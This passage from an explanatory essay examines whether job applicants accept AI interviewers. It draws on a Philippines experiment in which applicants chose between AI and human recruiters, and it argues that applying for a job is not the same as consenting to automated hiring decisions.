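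Needing a job can explain why people go through a hiring process they dislike, but not why the Filipino applicants chose the AI, since they could have had a human interviewer for the same job. None of these experiments varied how badly people needed work, so its effect on applications is still a reasonable guess. People who would rather talk to a person also put up with AI when the only alternative is no interview, or they drop out and are missing from the employer's figures.

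Interviews with human recruiters may also be worse than people imagine when they answer a poll. The Filipino recruiters made hurried screening calls and ended about a quarter of them early because the applicant failed to meet some requirement, while the AI ended about 7% of its interviews early. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least nine topics, compared with a median of five for the recruiters. An applicant who wants a chance to speak might reasonably prefer the AI to a hurried recruiter, but an attentive recruiter to either.

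A pleasant surprise may explain why applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, but most chose between them before the interview began, and convenience better explains those choices. The AI was available at any hour, including right after the invitation arrived, which would have mattered most to remote applicants, who chose it more often. They didn't get a job any sooner, though, because recruiters took longer to review the AI's interviews. The typical successful remote applicant started work after 22 days with an AI interview and 19 days with a human one.

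Applicants may also have thought the AI would improve their chances. Those who chose it scored slightly lower on the language and reasoning tests than those who chose a human. Perhaps they hoped for an easier interview, or felt less embarrassed about their English when talking to a machine, but the researchers didn't ask.

### Why applying is not consent

An employer can't tell from the number of applications it receives whether people accept its AI tool. The total leaves out everyone who read about the tool and left without applying, and it can include people who object to the tool but want the job. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, doubts about an employer's right to decide with AI were only moderately correlated with intending to withdraw.

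To consent, an applicant has to know what the software will do and be able to refuse it without losing her chance at the job. Many applicants can do neither. Job seekers in the ICO's focus groups couldn't recall any employer mentioning automation, and if every employer in a field uses similar software, even a well-informed applicant can't refuse it without giving up work in that field.

The applicants in the Philippines who chose their interviewer came closer to consenting, because they knew that one interviewer was an AI and could ask for a human without losing their chance at the job. But they agreed only to let an AI ask the questions. To find out whether applicants accept an AI decision, an employer would have to offer a human decision with the same wait and the same standard, and count how many people chose it. If the human decision took longer, some people would choose the AI just to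 get an answer sooner.

The majority's choice doesn't bind everyone else either. If the recruitment company abolished human interviews because 78% of applicants chose AI, it would take away the option that about 2,800 applicants in the experiment chose.
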